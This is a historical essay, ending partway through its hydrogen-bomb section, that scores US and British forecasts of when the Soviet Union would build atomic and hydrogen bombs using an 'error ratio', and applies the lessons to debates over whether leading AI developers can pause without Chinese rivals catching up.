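# Historical forecasts of how long rivals would take to match a technology leader, and what they imply for AI

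## What a catch-up forecast is and how to score one

A catch-up forecast is a dated estimate of when one country or developer (the follower) will reach a capability that another (the leader) already has or is about to have. Governments have made such forecasts mostly about weapons. After 1945, US officials tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb, then its first hydrogen bomb and long-range rockets, and later officials did the same for other countries. Many of those followers have since reached the capability in question, so we can compare the forecast dates with the actual ones. The comparison can help show whether leaders usually overestimate how long a rival needs.

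People now ask this about AI. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He also put a limit on the slowdown. In a passage that Zilan Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he said that if US companies slow by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the same problem for a single company, which could lose its place at the frontier by pausing alone, without making the world safer.

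The downside of a pause, meaning a halt or marked slowdown by the leading developers while followers continue, therefore depends on how soon a follower would catch up. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough and got no clear answer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the present Chinese lag at about six to seven months. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that a few months of research matter so much, because he thinks the real US advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. Still, anyone planning a pause needs an estimate of when a follower would catch up, and the historical record is one of the few ways to judge how far to trust such estimates.

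### Who writes the estimates

Most of the historical forecasts come from US intelligence agencies. From 1946 to 1950, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for estimating when the Soviet Union would first produce an atomic bomb (Donald Steury, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, 2005). In the fall of 1950, the agencies wrote the first National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a document that gives their agreed judgment on a question.

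The CIA's *How National Intelligence Estimates Are Made*, written in the early 1960s, describes the procedure. A CIA staff drew up a list of questions about the foreign country. Each agency answered the questions in its own field, and the CIA staff turned the answers into a draft. Representatives of the agencies then went through the draft word by word, which could take twenty or more day-long meetings for a long paper. An agency that still disagreed wrote a footnote of dissent, and the agency heads approved the final text. In a crisis the whole process took only a few hours. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, has run the process since the 1970s, and the steps have changed little.

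One NIE can contain several dates because of the dissents, so a scorer has to say whose date is being tested. An NIE also covers only the foreign country. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* notes that NIEs do not directly compare US and foreign capabilities. The agencies give a date for the follower, and the reader has to work out how far that is behind the leader.

### "Earliest possible" and "most probable"

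Estimators often give two dates for the same event, the earliest possible and the most probable. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007) gave late 2009 as the earliest possible date by which Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, but described that date as very unlikely and said Iran would probably reach the capability between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in part and thought Iran was unlikely to reach it before 2013. The practice dates back to at least 1948, when the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave both an "earliest date by which it is remotely possible" and a "most probable date".

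The earliest possible date is meant for people who must prepare for the worst. A State Department cover note to a July 1949 estimate of the Soviet bomb explained that military planners gave priority to being safe, and so assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, writes that analysts hedged toward the worst plausible case in Cold War estimates because they believed that underestimating a threat could bring defeat, while overestimating it would only waste money. If this caution were the only influence, official forecasts would tend to put rivals' arrivals too early. A rival that arrives before the "earliest possible" date has therefore beaten a forecast meant to be cautious.

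The "most probable" date in a forecast can mean the single likeliest year or the midpoint of the analysts' expectations, and the two can be years apart. It is unclear which the CIA meant in its 1948 memorandum. If analysts give a rival a 20% chance of arriving within three years, a 25% chance of arriving in the fourth year, and a 55% chance spread thinly over later years, the fourth year is the likeliest, but the rival will more likely than not arrive after it. Forecasts of difficult projects often have this shape, because a project expected to take four years can finish at most four years early but can run a decade late. So if forecasters judged the odds perfectly and reported the likeliest year, most rivals would arrive after the reported date. If most arrived before it, that would be fairly strong evidence that the forecasters had allowed too much time.

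### What a rival can do and what it will do

Estimating what a rival can do (its capabilities) is different from estimating what it will choose to do (its intentions). In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, the CIA estimator Abbot Smith defined capabilities as courses of action that a foreign nation could take and that would affect US security if it did. He distinguished estimating these from predicting what a nation will do, which he thought depended partly on "divination, and luck".

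He had borrowed the idea from the armed forces. Harold Kehm, in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, recalled that the older military doctrine asked officers to guess the enemy's mission and reason from there. After the First World War, reformers decided that officers could not guess this reliably enough. An instructor at the US Army's staff school used to illustrate the problem with a German general who changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders.

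In the 2007 Iran estimate, the agencies nearly reversed their judgment of Iran's intentions but hardly changed their view of when it could succeed. In 2005 they had high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. In 2007 they had high confidence that it had halted its weapons programme in the fall of 2003. Their 2005 forecast was that Iran could have a weapon no earlier than the early-to-mid 2010s, and their 2007 forecast was that it could have the uranium to make one in 2010–2015.

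A catch-up forecast usually combines a judgment of what a rival can do with a judgment of how hard it will try, and analysts often don't say so. "Five years" may mean five years if the rival tries as hard as it can, or five years given how hard the analysts expect it to try. If a rival never makes the attempt, that doesn't show that a forecast of its capability was wrong. It is therefore fair to score forecasts only for rivals that pursued the capability, and even then a late arrival may reflect low priority more than technical difficulty.

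### Lag and the error ratio

The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching the same one. A forecast is too slow if it predicted that the follower would arrive later than it did, and too fast if it predicted an earlier arrival. "Arrival" can mean either a first demonstration, which is the first successful test or launch, or deployment, which means fielding the capability in militarily or economically significant numbers. Someone has to choose what number counts as significant. US estimators in the 1950s counted a Soviet long-range missile force as operational once it had ten launchers, a threshold that Garthoff calls arbitrary. The distinction between demonstration and deployment also applies to AI. Parrack's argument about computing power is partly about deployment, since more computing power lets a country run more AI workers across its economy.

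To compare forecasts that looked two years ahead with forecasts that looked twenty years ahead, it helps to divide the time the follower took by the time the forecaster allowed:

error ratio = (date of arrival − date of forecast) ÷ (date predicted for arrival − date of forecast)

A ratio of 1 is a perfect forecast. Below 1 the forecast was too slow, and above 1 it was too fast.

In an invented example, country A tests a new missile in January 2000. In January 2002, its analysts predict that country B will test one in January 2010, eight years away. B tests one in January 2006, four years after the forecast. The error ratio is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5, so B needed half the time that the analysts allowed. B lagged A by six years, while the forecast implied ten. If the analysts had also given January 2007 as the earliest possible date, the ratio for that date would be 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, and B would have beaten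 that date too.

Suppose A's leaders had relied on the forecast and, in January 2002, paused work on their next missile for six years. They would have expected the pause to end two years before B matched their existing missile, but B matched it after four years, with two years of the pause remaining.

An ordinary average of the ratios gives more weight to forecasts that are too fast, because their ratios can be any number above 1, while the ratios for forecasts that are too slow all fall between 0 and 1. For example, if one rival takes half the forecast time and another takes double, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, so the forecasts look too fast overall, even though the two errors are equal and opposite in proportion. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.5 × 2, is 1. With more than a handful of forecasts, the median is a simple alternative.

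A worse weakness is that the ratio depends heavily on when the forecast is issued. Suppose A's analysts reissue their prediction in December 2005, still naming January 2010. B's test is now one month away and the predicted date is 49 months away, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 49, or about 0.02. The predicted date is still four years off, but the forecast now looks twenty-five times worse. The CIA, for example, last circulated its old projection for the Soviet bomb five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. Such a near-zero ratio does show that the analysts had failed to notice how close the rival was, but it is a poor guide to how badly they misjudged the length of the whole project.

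Forecasters can also repeat an interval instead of a date. Suppose analysts say every January from 2000 to 2010 that a rival is "five years away", and the rival arrives in January 2011. The 2000 forecast has an error ratio of 11 ÷ 5, or 2.2, because it put the arrival much too early. The 2006 forecast is exactly right, and the 2010 forecast has a ratio of 0.2. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) describes a similar pattern in US forecasts about Iran. From the mid-1990s, US intelligence put an Iranian weapons capability five to ten years away, and the National Intelligence Estimates of 2001 and 2005 kept the same interval, which one observer called a "rolling estimate". An error ratio therefore means little without the date of the forecast, because the earliest version of a repeated forecast tests foresight over a longer period than the last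 one does.

### Traps in judging the record

Failed forecasts are easier to collect than successful ones. Steury writes that when the US government broke up ORE in late 1950, the office's failure to foresee the Soviet bomb came first among the specific complaints. ORE had also maintained, against opposition, that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Later research supported that judgment, but at the time it only added to the office's isolation.

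A hypothetical office makes twenty catch-up forecasts, of which twelve turn out about right, four too slow and four too fast. Each slow one ends in a public shock, an inquiry and a few books. The fast ones are mostly forgotten, because no particular day marks a rival's failure to catch up. A historian who relies on those books will conclude that the office was always too slow, when it was too slow only one time in five. Listing only the rivals that caught up causes a similar error, because it leaves out many of the forecasts that were too fast. Forecasts about rivals that have not caught up have no final ratio of actual to forecast time, but they do have a minimum. If analysts gave a rival five years and twelve have passed, the ratio is at least 2.4.

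Other forecasts are too vague to score. "Country B may acquire the missile within the next decade" is compatible with anything B does. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser (2012) reviewed 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16 (4%) expressed any probability in numbers, even counting phrases such as "close to even". Another 70 (18%) listed a range of outcomes without saying, even in words, how likely each one was.

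Words such as "unlikely" are better than "may", but a single case is hardly enough to score them. The National Intelligence Council used "unlikely" for anything below an even chance and warned that an unlikely event could still happen. If A's analysts call a test before 2010 unlikely and B tests in 2006, the less likely outcome may have occurred. But if they call a hundred events unlikely and sixty of them happen, they are underestimating the chances.

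Counting hits and misses does not fix this. Friedman and Zeckhauser show that such a "batting average" rewards false certainty, and the same arithmetic applies to catch-up forecasts. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 60% chance that B will test before 2010. If she simply predicts that it will, her expected score is 0.6 points. If she reports her honest odds and scores the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, she can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, so she does better by hiding her doubt. The error ratio has a related flaw, because it measures only the accuracy of the central date, not the width of the range the analyst put around it.

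The remaining difficulty is choosing which event counts as matching the leader. Readers of an estimate easily substitute their own. The 2007 Iran estimate defined "nuclear weapons program" in a footnote as weapon design and covert uranium work, excluding Iran's declared civil enrichment. In *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, Gregory Treverton (2013) recounts how the footnote was overlooked in the public row that followed, although civil enrichment was what US policy was trying to stop.

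In the invented missile case, suppose the analysts had written in January 2002 only that B would "have the missile" by January 2010. B first tests the missile successfully in January 2006, puts the first one into service in January 2009, and has a hundred in the field by January 2013. If the forecast meant the first successful test, the ratio is 0.5 and the forecast date was far too late. If it meant the first missile in service, the ratio is about 0.9 and the forecast was good. If it meant a hundred missiles in the field, the ratio is about 1.4 and the forecast date was too early. The scorer has to take the event from the forecasters' own wording and, where that wording is ambiguous, give the ratio for each possible event.

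## Forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. In the meantime, US officials, generals and scientists made many forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and nearly all of them gave a date that was too late. The CIA's last estimate before the Soviet test implied a lag of eight years.

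An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium as its explosive material. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it takes huge plants. A nuclear reactor running on natural uranium produces plutonium, which engineers then extract chemically. Both routes begin with uranium ore, so a forecaster who thinks a rival is short of ore will expect its bomb to take longer.

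### The CIA's estimates

ORE gave its first date for a Soviet bomb on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of ORE 3/1, a paper covering several Soviet weapons programmes. According to Steury, the analysts thought the Soviets would probably bring a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953 and could have a stockpile by 1956. They had very little evidence and warned that any projection ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork".

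In June 1947 they named January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb. That December they wrote that a bomb was doubtful before 1953 and almost certainly impossible before 1951, but that they could not estimate a probable date. By July 1948 they gave mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. This estimate went to President Truman with a CIA note that the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence agencies of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed with it.

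According to Burr (2009), who edits declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, an inter-agency estimate of July 1949 kept both dates but added that the earliest would be mid-1951 if the Soviets were using only one method to make bomb material. ORE repeated its mid-1953 forecast on 24 August 1949 and again on 20 September, three weeks after the test, when its own director already suspected that one had happened. An Air Force plane had picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific. Burr reports in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman on 9 September that the most likely cause appeared to be an atomic explosion in Asia.

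The table scores these estimates against the first Soviet test.

| Date of estimate | Predicted date | Months allowed | Months taken | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950–1953 (midpoint) | 62 | 34 | 0.55 |
| June 1947 | January 1950, earliest | 31 | 27 | 0.87 |
| December 1947 | 1951, earliest | 36.5 | 20.5 | 0.56 |
| December 1947 | 1953, "doubtful" before then | 60.5 | 20.5 | 0.34 |
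| July 1948 | mid-1950, earliest | 24 | 14 | 0.58 |
| July 1948 | mid-1953, most probable | 60 | 14 | 0.23 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950, earliest | 12 | 2 | 0.17 |
| July 1949 | mid-1953, most probable | 48 | 2 | 0.04 |

Every ratio is below 1, even those for dates the analysts meant as the earliest possible. The July 1949 ratios are tiny mainly because the test came so soon afterward, but the Soviets also tested their bomb before the midpoint of the 1946 range and before the "absolute lower limit" given in 1947.

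In October 1949 Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, ten months after the test. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb, which was nearly four years after the test. One of McMahon's colleagues called this a "very bad mis-estimate".

ORE 3/1 is easier to defend because its wording is ambiguous. A bomb at "the stage of production" could mean a first bomb or production in quantity. Burr writes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not begin producing them in quantity until 1953. If the phrase meant production in quantity, the midpoint of the estimate's range was a year or two early, with a ratio of about 1.3. The July 1948 estimate is not ambiguous in this way, since it gives a date for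 the completion of the first bomb. After the test, Air Force intelligence overestimated Soviet progress on deployment. It estimated in October 1949 that the Soviets could already deliver atomic bombs to targets in the northwestern United States.

### Generals, scientists and the British

Michael Gordin's history *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares three estimates that General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project that built the US bomb, gave in three months. In September 1945 Groves estimated that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" its effort was and how far it neglected secrecy. In November he told the Senate that a secret Soviet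 project would probably take 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20.

Groves had asked US industrialists what the Soviets could build. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a meeting on 1 June 1945 at which heads of the firms behind the Manhattan Project gave their views. Walter Carpenter of DuPont said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the US one at Hanford, even if they had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that, with German help, they could have a pilot plant for separating uranium with electromagnets in nine months, but would need at least three years to get a full one running. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought they would need at least ten years for a plant that separates uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers.

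A country needs only one of these plants to make a bomb, so a sensible forecast starts from the quickest workable route. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium. Carpenter's four or five years, counted from June 1945, end between mid-1949 and mid-1950, and the Soviets tested their bomb in August 1949. The match was partly luck, because his estimate covered only the plant and he said "at least". Still, all three figures were well below Groves's 20 years.

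Groves hardly changed his mind. In the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948, he wrote that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. His evidence was the size of the American plans. One plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had needed 12,000 construction drawings, and the plans for the Oak Ridge site alone would have weighed more than 230 tons. These figures don't show how much of the American work a second country would have to repeat. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb.

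The table gives other dated forecasts, most of them from Gordin's collection, with ratios for the first test.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years (peacetime pace) | 0.56 to 0.39 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 0.64 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 0.25 to 0.19 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years | 1.86 |
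| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | March 1946 | about 5 years | 0.69 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | at least 4 years | 0.33 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 0.45 |
| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | about 4 years | 0.20 |

Vandenberg's first forecast was the only one that predicted a Soviet bomb too soon, and he soon abandoned it. By April 1946 he was writing that the atomic "secret" would probably last no more than five years, which was correct. Compton, by contrast, said he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

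Bethe and Seitz had both worked on the US bomb. Their article "How Close Is the Danger?" assessed the motives, scientific talent, technical ability, starting point and uranium access of the Soviet Union, France, China, Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina. They concluded that any of several "determined" nations could match the US work in about five years. According to a 1946 review in Time's *Science* section, they thought a country could do this without stolen secrets. Because they were forecasting capability, the fact that Sweden and Argentina never built a bomb does not count against them.

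After the Soviet test, Time's *Science* section called such early guesses "remarkably accurate". It counted the Soviet effort from Hiroshima, a little over four years before the test. But Bethe and Seitz published in March 1946, so their five years ended in 1951, about a year and a half too late. They were still much closer than Groves or the CIA. Szilard's six years also ended in 1951.

Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb in the mid- to late 1950s and that only the Air Force got the date right. Gordin agrees that the Air Force favoured a short timeline and the Navy a long one. He suspects self-interest, because the Air Force would deliver atomic bombs and the Navy may have feared that they would make it obsolete. But in July 1948 Air Force intelligence had endorsed the CIA's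 estimate of mid-1953, so although some officers may have argued for an earlier date, the service's formal estimate was as wrong as everyone else's.

The British committee, which gave the British government agreed intelligence judgments, also relied mainly on the Soviet shortage of uranium. Its date, January 1951, was two and a half years earlier than the CIA's most probable date. Steury does not say whether the committee meant it as a likely date or the earliest possible one. If it was the earliest possible date, the British did worse than the CIA, whose earliest date was mid-1950.

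Gordin finds that forecasters with more access to secret information tended to give later, less accurate dates. Groves knew, as most commentators did not, that the United States and its allies controlled about 97% of the world's known uranium. He also knew how large the American industrial effort had been. The physicists thought mostly about the physics, which Soviet scientists could certainly manage. The pattern rests on a handful of people, though, and the date of each forecast also matters. Bethe and Seitz predicted in early 1946 that the Soviets would need five years. In mid-1948 the CIA's analysts also predicted five years, so they expected a bomb two years later than Bethe and Seitz had, despite having had two more years to learn that the Soviets were making progress.

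Gordin writes that forecasters who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. They seldom explained whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, so nobody could easily tell that the predicted date had moved back. Their agreement also looked like confirmation, although their reasons often differed.

### How the CIA arrived at 1953

The ORE analysts who followed the Soviet project were nuclear physicists and engineers, and many had come from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to track Soviet work through published research, but Soviet secrecy made that impossible. Instead they estimated factors such as Soviet industrial capacity and uranium supply, and used the history of the US project to turn those estimates into dates for a Soviet bomb.

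In their June 1947 report, the analysts judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans had then needed another 31 months to reach their first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date in the report. The analysts called this the worst case because it assumed that the Soviets would now move as fast as the Americans had.

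Steury argues that US experience was a poor guide to Soviet progress. The Soviets could draw on published and stolen American information, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work, all good reasons to expect a follower to be faster than the leader. Yet the predicted date that depended most directly on the US timetable, January 1950, was only four months late, and none of ORE's later dates came as close. Simply adding the length of the US effort, which Gordin puts at three and a half years, to August 1945 would have done about as well, giving February 1949, six months before the Soviet test. Most of the error came from the analysts' adjustments to the US timetable for obstacles they thought the Soviets faced.

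The main obstacle was uranium ore. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with only 1–2%. An Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, bought up foreign supplies to keep the Soviets from getting them. Analysts therefore expected the shortage of ore to set the pace of the Soviet project, and thought it outweighed anything the Soviets had gained from German scientists or spying.

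The shortage was real, and Gordin counts it among the things that most slowed the Soviets. The analysts' mistake was to trust an estimate of Soviet ore reserves based on prewar geological surveys. Before the war, uranium had few uses beyond yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had searched for it. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Ural Mountains that the surveys had missed. US analysts knew the Soviets were prospecting but had no direct evidence of those mines. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, later suggested that Soviet deception had misled the Americans, but Steury finds that the old surveys are enough to explain the error.

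#### The Bitterfeld calcium

The analysts also had evidence that pointed to much more uranium. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld in East Germany had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January 1947 US intelligence had confirmed the order and learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to a very high purity.

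Pure calcium can be used to turn uranium compounds into uranium metal for reactor fuel. The purity matters because traces of elements such as boron absorb neutrons and stop the nuclear reaction. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that he and his colleagues checked for an innocent explanation. US firms made only three to five tons of calcium a year for non-atomic uses. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. German industry had not needed 30 tons a month of the distilled metal.

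Analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But ORE believed the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in stock and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, which would last less than four years at that rate.

The June 1947 report said that the calcium seemed to be for two plutonium-producing reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but that Soviet ore reserves could not support a project of that size. Either Soviet planners were ordering huge amounts of calcium for uranium they would never have, or the estimate of their ore was wrong. The analysts kept the estimate and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt blames "hubris", saying it did not occur to them that the Soviets might know what they were doing.

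Better evidence began to arrive in July 1947, when a source inside the factory supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. Earlier reports had placed a team of German uranium specialists there, and one visitor had said they were working "on a production scale". Later that year a US laboratory tested samples of the calcium and found it pure enough for atomic work. Wartime aerial photographs of the factory were consistent with the source's production figures.

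Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists, were used to hard data and may have distrusted reports from secret sources. This could explain their caution in June 1947, when they had little more than interviews with engineers. It is a weaker explanation for 1948, when they also had shipping papers and a chemical analysis. A month after the Soviet test, Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, complained that the uranium estimates had rested entirely on geological reasoning.

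#### More precise and less accurate

In the July 1948 memorandum, the CIA told Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low, and it raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could make. It now thought they could have at most 20 bombs by 1955 if they completed the first in 1953, or 50 if they completed it in 1950. But it did not change its forecast of when they would complete the first bomb. If a shortage of uranium was the reason for expecting a late bomb, a higher estimate of the supply should have brought the date forward. Six months later, the analysts wrote that the available information did not justify a reappraisal.

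The analysts also expected export controls to delay the Soviet bomb. Western governments had restricted sales of equipment that could help process uranium, and in March 1948 ORE judged that shortages of laboratory equipment were holding up the Soviet plants. Steury thinks this belief in the controls probably explains why ORE moved its estimate toward 1953. Lowenhaupt, whose office had helped to get the controls imposed, later doubted that anyone could say how much the controls had slowed the Soviets, if at all. The analysts had also heard that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority was worried about the lack of progress. This could have meant that the project was in trouble or that Stalin was about to push it harder.

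In October 1946 ORE gave a four-year range that began four months after the actual test. By July 1948 it had settled on a single most probable date near the end of that range, while admitting that it still couldn't determine the exact status of the Soviet project. Steury describes the estimates as becoming more precise and less accurate. The analysts had grown more confident that the Soviets were short of ore and that export controls were working. Both assumptions pointed to a later bomb, but neither was evidence of how far the Soviets had actually got.

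### Why the forecasts were too slow

Houghton blames the forecasting errors on contempt for Soviet industry. Groves and the industrialists assumed that the Soviets would have to build a bomb exactly as the Americans had, and judged them incapable of it. One DuPont official told Groves that Soviet workers had let the machinery at a plant in Moscow "pound itself to death". Many officials also believed that good science was impossible under a communist dictatorship. This explanation fits Groves and Truman well but ORE less well, because the ore figures gave ORE's analysts a specific reason to predict a late date. The British committee relied on the same reason.

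Gordin is kinder to Groves, because the uranium shortage, the damaged factories and the needs of the civilian economy did hold the Soviets back, as Groves had predicted. In Gordin's view, Groves failed to foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome these obstacles. Stalin could take resources from an impoverished population without facing unrest, and he could strip Eastern Europe of industrial equipment. On this account Groves misjudged Soviet effort more than Soviet ability. Groves's own figures partly support this, because in September 1945 he had allowed five years for a major industrial effort, much less than for a peacetime one. The error ratio is 0.78 if the five years covered the whole project, but 0.49 if they were to follow the three years of scientific work, in which case he misjudged Soviet ability as well.

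In *The Nuclear Spies*, Houghton puts more weight on organisation. During the war, Groves controlled all US intelligence on the German bomb programme, and the Americans correctly concluded that Germany was far behind. After the war, the government split atomic intelligence among several agencies, and Houghton thinks a single strong office would have seen the Soviet test coming. A committee that examined the CIA in early 1949 had already criticised its lack of coordination on scientific intelligence.

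The three reviewers in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, *Book Review Roundtable*, reject Houghton's argument. Timothy McDonnell points out that the Americans became sure about Germany only after they had invaded and could question its scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner adds that if nearly every official believed the Soviets were years away, a central office would only have given the same mistake more authority. Groves's forecasts strengthen this objection, since he was the most natural choice to run such an office and was predicting a longer wait than the CIA was.

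Nancy Gallagher goes further and argues that Groves and his allies manufactured the consensus because they wanted to compete with the Soviets instead of agreeing to international control of atomic energy, and the prospect of a long US monopoly supported their case. She says they shut out scientists who knew better, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the US bomb. Several scientists and diplomats did predict in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. But Oppenheimer wrote in an April 1948 letter that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and he later admitted that this was a bad guess, so giving him more influence over the estimates in 1948 would probably not have improved them.

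McDonnell is right that the Soviet Union was very hard to spy on. The United States had no agents there, and when the CIA began dropping recruits in by air in 1949, the Soviets arrested and shot almost all of them. But the Bitterfeld episode shows that missing information was only part of the problem, because ORE had evidence of a large programme and explained it away. ORE may also have been distracted. Steury counts about 80 ORE estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb, and from 1948 the office was preoccupied with Berlin and the Italian elections.

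### How much espionage mattered

The Soviets had several well-placed spies in the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was arrested a few months after the Soviet test. Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, writes that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Jackson, who introduces the roundtable, notes that scholars still disagree about how much the spying helped, and he thinks Houghton downplays its role.

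If Holloway's figure is right, the Soviets would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without their spies. The CIA's most probable date would still have been two to three years late, and the error ratio for its July 1948 forecast would have been between 0.43 and 0.63 instead of 0.23. Espionage can therefore account for roughly a quarter to a half of the CIA's error. It could account for all of the error in the forecasts by Szilard and by Bethe and Seitz, which both pointed to 1951.

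The Soviets also benefited from what the Americans made public. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and in August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the Manhattan Project that described both ways of making bomb material. Steury calls the certainty that a bomb was possible an "incalculable" advantage, and nobody seems to have quantified it. Every forecaster knew the Soviets had this advantage, which was not true of espionage.

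Forecasters should also have allowed for theft, even if nobody could say how much the Soviets had stolen. Gordin writes that Groves knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on his project but seems not to have considered it in his estimates. The CIA's analysts considered it but concluded that the Soviets had gained nothing from it, and they still held that view in July 1950, after Fuchs's arrest.

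## Forecasts of the Soviet hydrogen bomb

The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested what it called a hydrogen bomb nine months later, on 12 August 1953, and a far more powerful type on 22 November 1955. In June 1953, US intelligence agencies had judged a full-scale Soviet test very unlikely before mid-1954. Whether they were wrong depends mainly on whether the August 1953 test counts as a hydrogen bomb test.

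An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, also uses fusion, the joining of light atoms, and needs a fission explosion to start the fusion. Some early devices were still mainly fission bombs, with a limited amount of fusion adding to their power. Engineers could not make these much more powerful without making them too big for an aircraft. The later two-stage type, in which a fission bomb sets off a separate thermonuclear part, has almost no upper limit on its explosive power.

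The US device of November 1952, code-named Mike, had two stages and yielded about 10 megatons, equivalent to 10 million tons of TNT or roughly 500 times the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 was of the limited type. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that it yielded 0.4 megatons, with about 20% of the energy coming from fusion. The Soviet bomb of November 1955 had two stages and yielded 1.6 megatons, after its designers had halved its power for safety.

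### The estimate of June 1953

On 9 June 1953 the agencies approved NIE-65, a general estimate of Soviet and allied strength through 1957, which reported "no evidence that thermonuclear weapons are being developed" in the Soviet Union (CIA, 1953). The agencies thought the Soviets might still test thermonuclear reactions by mid-1953, using information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but that a full-scale device based on it was "very unlikely" before mid-1954. They added that Soviet scientists might have found their own approaches, which would make field tests possible by mid-1954, and that tests of advanced models might come sooner if the Soviets had learned about later US work.

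The agencies had no evidence because they could see so little. Drawing on Soviet archives and his own work on the 1955 bomb, Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that the Soviet government ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb on 26 February 1950. On 15 June 1953, six days after the agencies approved NIE-65, Soviet physicists signed the final report on the bomb they would test that August. They expected it to yield 200 to 400 kilotons.

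The Soviets were too optimistic about their own progress, so a spy who had read their plans would also have got the date wrong, but in the other direction. The order of February 1950 called for testing a model in June 1952. In December 1951 the government moved the date to March 1953, and the test took place five months after that, in August. The error ratios are about 1.5 for the first plan and 1.3 for the second.

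### Which test counts

The agencies had judged a Soviet test of a full-scale thermonuclear device very unlikely before mid-1954, almost thirteen months after the forecast. If the August 1953 bomb counts as such a device, the test came after only two months, so the forecast was much too slow, with an error ratio of 0.17. If only a two-stage bomb counts, the forecast was right, because the Soviets tested one well after mid-1954. The error ratio is then 2.3, but this doesn't make the forecast too fast, because the agencies had not predicted a test in mid-1954.

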